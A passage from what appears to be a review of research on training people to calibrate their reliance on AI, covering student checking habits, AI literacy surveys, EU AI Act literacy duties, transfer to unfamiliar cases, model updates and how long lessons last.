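People can also learn about a tool by using it in a group. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) describes a child welfare agency whose staff used a tool called 7ei every time a team discussed a case, with supervisors present. It complemented the agency's courses on caring for traumatised children. Of the 20 people interviewed, 15 found it helpful to keep working with the tool in meetings, and 11 said it added to an already heavy workload.

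A worker's mistaken belief about a tool might last for years unless a colleague corrects it in such a meeting. But a group can also share a mistaken belief, as the Allegheny workers did about family size. The interviews record that caseworkers came to trust 7ei but don't show whether their decisions improved.

### How students learn to check

Students also seem to learn to check AI output mostly by themselves. In *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, Hossain (2026) surveyed 382 undergraduates at one American university and interviewed 14 of them. All 14 had come across citations invented by a chatbot. They had learned to verify its output mainly by trial and error, without formal teaching. One engineering student described going back to the textbook and "trying to disprove" what the AI had written.

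Many teachers may not be ready to help students with AI. Hossain cites a late-2025 survey by Watson and Rainie in which 68% of 1,057 American faculty members said their institution had not prepared them to use generative AI in teaching and mentoring. The sample was not representative, so the true share could be quite different. But in another survey that Hossain cites, 92% of 1,041 British undergraduates said in 2025 that they used AI in some form.

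Younger pupils may have less experience with generative AI. Only 34 of the 109 Greek pupils who took Sivenas's course in autumn 2025 had used it before. The course gave the other 75 a chance to learn about invented answers before they had formed habits.

Teachers' rules may influence students' use of AI as much as their lessons do. In Hossain's study, 11 of the 14 students interviewed said the instructor's AI policy was the main influence on whether they used AI in a course. A policy can reduce how much students use a chatbot, but students don't learn from it which answers to doubt.

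### Does AI literacy go with better reliance?

Students in Hossain's survey also rated their own AI literacy, using statements such as "I can detect errors and bias in AI-generated content". Some students were "dependent" users, who hand over writing tasks with little checking, and others were "strategic" users, who use AI deliberately and verify the output. Each additional point on the seven-point literacy scale was associated with about nine times lower odds of being a dependent user rather than a strategic one.

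This result is less reliable than it sounds, because only 17 students were dependent users. The two questionnaires also overlap. One of the statements that defined strategic users was "I verify facts in AI-generated text against authoritative sources", and a student who feels good at catching errors will probably agree with it whether or not they catch many.

The literacy score also averaged two scales, one for knowledge of AI and one for past experience with it, and the model included experience again as a separate variable. When the two are separated, an extra point of knowledge went with odds of dependent use about a third as high, while an extra point of experience went with more than double the odds. Using AI a lot evidently doesn't substitute for understanding it, although students who depend on AI also gain more experience with it.

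The link between using AI and feeling good about one's writing also varied with AI literacy. Each additional point of overall reliance on AI went with a rise of 1.28 points in how much students with high literacy felt it helped their originality, compared with 1.02 points among students with low literacy. Dependent use was more strongly linked to confidence in writing among students with low literacy, with a rise of 0.92 points compared with 0.71 for those with high literacy.

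Hossain interprets the second result as a sign that literacy limits the inflated self-belief that comes with dependent use. But the survey didn't measure how well students wrote, so it can't show whose self-belief was inflated. Both effects are tiny, each explaining less than 1% of the variation between students. They came from a set of 13 tests, and neither would pass the stricter threshold usually applied to that many (*p* < 0.004).

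Hossain discusses another flaw in the outcome questions, which asked what students used AI to achieve. A student who wrote an original essay alone would therefore get a low score for originality. Strategic users averaged 1.85 out of 7 on the originality question and dependent users 4.35. If an AI course made students more independent, a university that judged it by such a questionnaire could conclude that it had failed.

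### Why correlation can't show that training works

Hossain surveyed each student only once, so even a perfect questionnaire couldn't have shown whether literacy causes careful use. Students who are careful by nature may both learn more about AI and check its answers more. Checking may also come first, since a student who keeps finding invented citations will come to feel knowledgeable about them.

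The same problem affects comparisons between trained and untrained staff. Suppose a firm has 100 careful employees, who check 80% of the AI's answers, and 100 hurried ones, who check 40%. It offers an optional course that has no effect, and 60 of the careful employees and 20 of the hurried ones sign up. Afterwards the trained employees check 70% of answers on average and the untrained ones 53%, so the course appears to have worked.

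The error can also make a good course look ineffective. If the firm sends only the hurried employees on a course that raises their checking from 40% to 60%, they will still check less than the careful employees who did not take it. A manager who compared the two groups might cancel the course.

Researchers can adjust for differences they measure, such as age or grades, but few surveys measure how careful people were before the training. Random assignment avoids this problem. Where it is impossible, measuring the same people's behaviour before and after the training is better than a single survey, although other changes in the same period, such as a new model, can still distort the comparison.

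### Legal duties to train users

The law can require people to use an AI tool without making sure they understand it. Saxena (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, describes caseworkers who were legally required to use algorithms although they had no statistical training.

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required organisations that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that staff had a "sufficient level of AI literacy". Organisations had to consider each person's knowledge and experience, the setting in which they would use the system, and the people it would affect. The duty applied from February 2025, but later that year the European Commission proposed replacing it with a duty on member states and the Commission itself to encourage AI literacy training. An amendment to the Act took effect in July 2026, so older summaries may not match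 the current wording.

The 2024 wording did not specify a syllabus, number of hours or test. An employer could have tried to meet it with a short talk on how language models work, similar to the text that did little to help the Estonian pupils. But the instruction to consider the setting suggested more useful training, such as teaching hotline staff which facts a risk score leaves out.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems will be more specific once they take effect. Under the 2024 text, the people who oversee such a system need the competence, training and authority to do so. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard or override the system's output. The Allegheny supervisors had the formal power to override a score, but some felt they couldn't use it freely. To meet such a rule in practice, an employer would have to look at how managers respond to overrides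 as well as what the training covers.

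## Tests of transfer and persistence

Employers hope that training will still help staff months later, on new kinds of work and perhaps with a newer model, but few experiments have tested any of this.

### Topics the lesson left out

The 2021 tutorial by Mozannar and colleagues covered nine of the 11 topics in the study's Wikipedia passages. The test also included questions on the other two, so it offers a small check of whether the training transferred to new topics.

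| Group | Nine taught topics | Two untaught topics |
|---|---|---|
| Full lesson | 56.8 ± 3.6 | 70.9 ± 10.5 |
| No lesson, AI's answer visible | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 72.9 ± 10.7 |

Both groups did better on the two untaught topics, which were probably easier. Those topics made up only about a tenth of the test questions, or roughly 75 answers per group, so the results are compatible with anything from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 13 for people who had the lesson.

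A larger test would still have shown little about transfer, because the researchers randomly decided whether the simulated AI would always be right or always be wrong on each topic. Its failures on one topic therefore did not help people predict its record on another, and they could do no better on an untaught topic than rely on old habits. A real AI's weaknesses may extend across related topics, so someone who learned that it performs poorly on contract law might be right to become careful about employment law.

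### Cases unlike the AI's training data

*To Err Is AI!* points out that people often have to use AI on kinds of data that differ from what its developers tested. The AI's accuracy can drop sharply on such data. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) examined whether people rely on the AI less when this happens.

The researchers trained a simple program to predict whether defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. They trained it only on records of people aged 25 or over, then tested it on younger defendants too. A second program predicted reoffending within two years, with the age cut-off at 26. A third predicted which of five professions a person had from an online biography. The researchers trained it only on biographies of at least 281 characters and included shorter ones in the test.

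Each task had 1,296 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Most first worked through five or six examples, which showed the right answer, the program's prediction and the features that influenced that prediction. A control group saw two examples and never had the program's help. Everyone then judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The table gives the accuracy of the control group and of the program on the same cases.

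| Task | Cases | People alone | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | Aged 25 or over | 60.9% | 68.4% |
| | Under 25 | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | Aged 26 or over | 60.0% | 65.5% |
| | Under 26 | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | Longer biographies | 63.5% | 84.1% |
| | Shorter biographies | 68.4% | 76.6% |

People did worse than the program alone on familiar cases in all three tasks, whatever help they had. They did about as well as the program on the younger defendants, partly because the program was less accurate on those cases. They never did significantly better than the program.

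People's reliance shifted in a useful direction on the two tasks about defendants. They agreed with the program less often about younger defendants and less often when its predictions were wrong. On biographies, they agreed with it more often about short ones, and their agreement with its wrong answers did not fall.

One possible reason is that people used their own sense of difficulty as a cue. Younger defendants were harder for both people and the program to judge, so the cue would have worked. Short biographies were easier for people but harder for the program, so the cue would have misled them. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Some groups also couldn't see the program's predictions during the test, so their "agreement" meant only that their answers happened to match the program's.

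The examples taught people which features the program used, but not that it was weak on young defendants. Interviews with 15 people in a pilot study suggest that people can also apply such lessons too broadly. Some learned from the examples that a past failure to appear in court suggested a violation. They disagreed with the program on later cases where this feature pointed to a different answer, without weighing the other features.

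Chiang and Yin's short text did describe such a weakness, that AI gets worse with unfamiliar data, and it reduced over-reliance. They tested it in *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), a study of reliance under "covariate shift", in which the kinds of cases change after the AI is trained. The result is encouraging because people seem to have applied this general fact to particular cases, but they may only have become warier of every answer.

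To use such a lesson, people also have to recognise when a case is unfamiliar to the AI. A court officer who knows that a program's training data contained nobody under 25 can tell from the defendant's age. But someone who asks a chatbot about a rare tax rule has no simple way to find out how much the chatbot's training data covered that rule.

### Guessing one ability from another

Chatbot users tend to guess what a model can do from the answers they have already seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the rule behind these guesses the human generalisation function.

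To measure how far people generalise from a language model's answer, researchers asked people online how likely the model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then showed them how the model had answered a different question, asked for a new estimate, and measured the change. They collected 18,972 of these before-and-after estimates, using questions from 79 tasks that included mathematics, law and logical puzzles.

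Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate. For example, a correct answer about a television sitcom did little to change expectations about arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore used an algorithm to look for pairs that would change people's estimates, and they also trained a small language model to predict which pairs would do so. Given one pair that changed estimates and one that didn't, the model told them apart 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule based only on whether the first answer was right. This suggests that people generalise in fairly consistent ways.

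Wrong answers seem to change people's expectations of a model more than right ones. The predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. If a model failed a basic question about colours, people were likely to expect less of it on a complex chemistry question, but a correct answer about colours made little difference.

It is reasonable to judge how a person will do on one task from how they did on another, because people usually learn easy things before hard ones. Someone who can solve university physics problems can nearly always add. Language models don't follow the same order. In one of Vafa and colleagues' examples, Llama-2 70B worked out an economic quantity correctly but got a simple sum wrong. In another, it kept track of football players swapping positions and then failed on an almost identical question. According to *Human Misperception of Generative-AI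 Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026), people who see how someone does on one task can predict well how that person will do on another, but they predict poorly when the answers come from a language model.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people project human difficulty onto AI. They treat a failure on a task that humans find easy, or a success on one that humans find hard, as strong evidence about the AI's overall ability. In laboratory experiments, this distorted their beliefs and could lead to poor choices about using the AI.

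Suppose a good accountant gets an easy sum wrong 2% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time. A client who initially thinks an accountant is equally likely to be good or bad should, after seeing one mistake, be about 95% sure that the accountant is bad. Suppose also that a good AI system gets such sums wrong 10% of the time and a bad one 20%. Starting from the same even odds, the client should be only 67% sure after one mistake that the system is bad. A client who judged the AI as if it were an accountant would give up on it too readily.

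In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, failures on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than failures on hard ones, so the difficulty of the failed task may not always affect what people do. It may affect use less than it affects beliefs, or its effect on use may depend on the task.

People also seem slow to stop assuming that an AI that is good at one thing will be good at others. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants held this expectation even after seeing evidence against it, and they formed only a partial picture of the AI's strengths and weaknesses.

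After a lesson on one weakness, users may therefore judge the model's other abilities by what people find difficult. A user who learns that a model miscounts letters may stop trusting it with legal research, which is much harder for a person but may be easier for the model. A tutorial could limit this loss of trust by pairing each weakness with a task that is harder for people but that the model does well. None of these studies tested such a lesson.

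### False confidence in stronger models

Vafa and colleagues also scored eight language models on how well people's expectations matched what the models could do. For a single question, the score before rescaling is

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is the person's estimate of the chance that the model will be right, and *α* sets how much a wrong answer from the model counts compared with a right one. Someone who weighs mistakes this way should use the model only when *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*). This threshold is 50% when *α* = 1 and 99% when *α* = 99. The researchers rescaled the totals to run from 0 to 1. Three of the eight models are shown here.

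| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B), a small early model | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models when mistakes mattered little and lowest when they mattered a great deal. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

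The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. At the 99% threshold, the best and worst models' scores differ by only 0.013. Someone who gave every question a 62% chance without reading it would score about 0.38 or 0.39 at that threshold, whether the model was weak or strong. The scores also depend on a program's estimates of people's beliefs and on randomly chosen pairs of questions, most of which do not change people's expectations. A safer conclusion is that people's expectations gave them little warning of wrong answers from any of the eight models. All the models are now old, and people may have learned more about language models since.

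### Experience with other AI systems

Many employees have used several AI tools before their employer gives them a new one, and that experience might prepare them for it. He, Shorrer and Xia tested something close to this. Participants made economic choices, such as how much to risk or how long to wait for a larger payment, and then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, with a bonus for close predictions.

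On every problem, people's average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. People also tended to predict that GPT-4o would choose what they had chosen themselves. They did this about as much when predicting other people's choices, but those predictions were much more accurate. He, Shorrer and Xia found no evidence that people with more experience of generative AI made more accurate predictions.

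The experiment concerned preferences, which have no right or wrong answer, so it doesn't show that experienced users are equally bad at spotting factual mistakes. It also compared people who already differed in experience instead of giving some of them more. But people who delegate a choice rarely find out what they would have chosen after looking into it themselves, so they have little to learn from.

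In the spacecraft simulators, practice with missed alarms did not carry over even to the same aid's diagnoses, so trainers can't assume a lesson about one company's chatbot will carry over to another's.

### When the developer updates the model

Users who learn a model's weaknesses may lose the benefit when the model improves. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied updates that improve an AI's overall accuracy but worsen its joint performance with people, because the updates conflict with what users have learned about the AI.

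Suppose an AI reads 80 of every 100 invoices correctly, and all 20 of its errors are on invoices in foreign currencies. A clerk has learned to read those herself and gets 18 of them right, so together they read 98 of every 100 correctly. The developer then releases a version that reads 90 correctly. The effect on their combined accuracy depends on which ten invoices the new version misreads.

| Version | AI alone | Clerk keeps her old habits | Clerk learns the new errors |
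|---|---|---|---|
| Old: 20 errors on foreign invoices | 80 | 98 | 98 |
| New: 10 errors on handwritten domestic invoices | 90 | 88 | 99 |
| New: 10 errors on foreign invoices | 90 | 98 | 99 |

In the middle row, the clerk still reads the foreign invoices herself, although the AI now gets them all right, and she accepts its ten new errors on handwritten ones. As a result, she gets ten fewer invoices right in every 100 with the better AI. In the last row, her old habits still work, and their only drawback is some unnecessary reading.

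A developer could detect the difference before release by counting the cases that both the old and new versions get right. Of the 80 cases the old version got right, the new version gets 70 right in the middle row and all 80 in the last row. Average accuracy is 90% in both rows. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), an account of the same research, argues that developers' usual way of updating models ignores what practitioners have learned about when to trust the models.

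Relearning also takes time. One player in the assembly-line game needed dozens of rounds even with instant feedback. A clerk who finds out about mistakes weeks later would need much longer, and at first she would have no reason to suspect that anything has changed.

An update can also hurt users who have no old habits, by making them overconfident. Vafa and colleagues prove that a new model can be at least as good as the old one on every question and still be right less often on the questions people give it. In their example, the old model can do only arithmetic, and the new one can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Users who see it solve hard problems trust it with all mathematics. If they have 100 questions of each kind, they go from 100 right answers and no wrong ones to 200 right and 100 wrong. They are worse off only if a wrong answer harms them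 more than a right one helps.

He, Shorrer and Xia's theoretical model gives a similar result for people who underestimate how far an AI's choices differ from their own. Suppose the harm from delegating a decision is the square of the gap between the AI's choice and the best one, and users think the gap is half its real size. If the gap is 4, the real harm is 16 but users expect a harm of 4. If making the decision themselves is as bad for them as a harm of 3, they don't delegate. When the developer improves the AI and the gap shrinks to 3, users expect a harm of 2.25, so they delegate and suffer a harm of 9. A user who knew the real gap would not have delegated in either case.

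Developers can reduce the first problem by choosing updates that still handle the cases the AI used to get right, but this may mean giving up some accuracy. Where they can't, a short notice saying that the AI now reads foreign invoices reliably but makes mistakes on handwritten ones would be all the clerk needs. The notice would not correct people who overestimate the AI in general. They would need to see its failures alongside its successes.

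### Days and weeks later

Experiments that teach people when to rely on an AI and test them again after a month are hard to find. The French workshop tested its pupils two days later. The simulator experiment with 45 people tested them after a week. Forgetting probably doesn't explain its poor result on wrong diagnoses, since the same kind of practice hadn't helped with those on the day of training either.

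The longest study followed people for a month, but it taught them to judge news rather than to calibrate their trust in AI. In Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, 67 people judged whether news headlines and their pictures were real or fake, discussed their judgements with an AI, and then judged new items alone. Using the AI improved their performance by 21% on average. On new items without it, they did 15.3% worse in week 4 than in week 0.

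This study trained people to judge news, not AI, so it can't show whether a lesson about an AI's errors would last. The decline could also have other causes, such as boredom with the task after a month. But the decline matters for reliance, because people who become worse at judging news on their own are also less able to notice when an AI judges it wrongly. A test taken while people still had the AI would have shown only the improvement.

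Similar designs could test lessons about AI, but they need many more participants than a same-day test. Suppose an experiment has just enough participants to detect a lesson's immediate benefit. Detecting that half of this benefit has disappeared a month later requires comparing trained and untrained people at both times, which takes about 16 times as many participants if each person is tested only once. Testing the same people twice takes fewer participants, but the first test gives them extra practice, and some will not return for the second, as happened in the French study after only two days.

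A lasting lesson isn't always good, since a pupil who still believed the Estonian text's dated warning would reject many right answers from newer models. Researchers who test participants after a year should therefore use the AI people have by then, and count the right answers participants reject because of what they learned.

A lesson in how to check an answer may stay useful longer than a list of subjects the AI is weak in, because it doesn't depend on where a particular version fails. The French workshop comes closest to such a lesson, but nobody has tested its pupils after an update to the AI.

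The table lists the main experiments that taught people about an AI or about their own accuracy, or let them learn from results. It also includes the month-long news study for comparison.

| Study | What people learned from | Time from lesson to test | How the test differed from the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | Examples of a program's cues | Same session | New reviews of the same kind |
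| Mozannar and colleagues, 2021 | Examples of an AI's strengths and failures | Same session | New questions, about a tenth on untaught topics |
| Mozannar and colleagues, 2023 | Written rules with examples | Same session | New cases of the same kind |
| *To Err Is AI!* | Debugging an AI | Same session | New reviews, on which the AI was right more often |
| Liu and colleagues | Examples with explanations | Same session | Half the cases unlike the program's training data |
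| *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* | A model's stated and observed accuracy | Same session | New predictions of the same kind |
| Lu and Yin | Agreement with a model, without feedback | Same session | Harder predictions of the same kind |
| Jones and colleagues | Outcome feedback on four questions | Same session | A fifth question, on which the AI could break its pattern |
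| He, Kuiper and Gadiraju | Explanations of their own mistakes | Same session | New logic questions |
| Ma and colleagues | Feedback on their own confidence | Same session | New cases of the same kind, now with an AI |
| Puppart and Aru | A text on how ChatGPT fails | Same session | Puzzles that the text had not covered |
| Fan and colleagues | A game about training a language model | Same session | A different task, resisting persuasion |
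| Bahner and colleagues, 2008 | Practice with missed alarms | Right after practice | Same simulator, with a wrong diagnosis added |
| Clerc and colleagues | A workshop on prompts and answers | Two days | New science problems |
| Bahner and colleagues' account of a later experiment | Practice with missed alarms | One week | Same simulator, with a wrong diagnosis |
| Rani and colleagues | Discussing news with an AI | Up to four weeks | New items without the AI |
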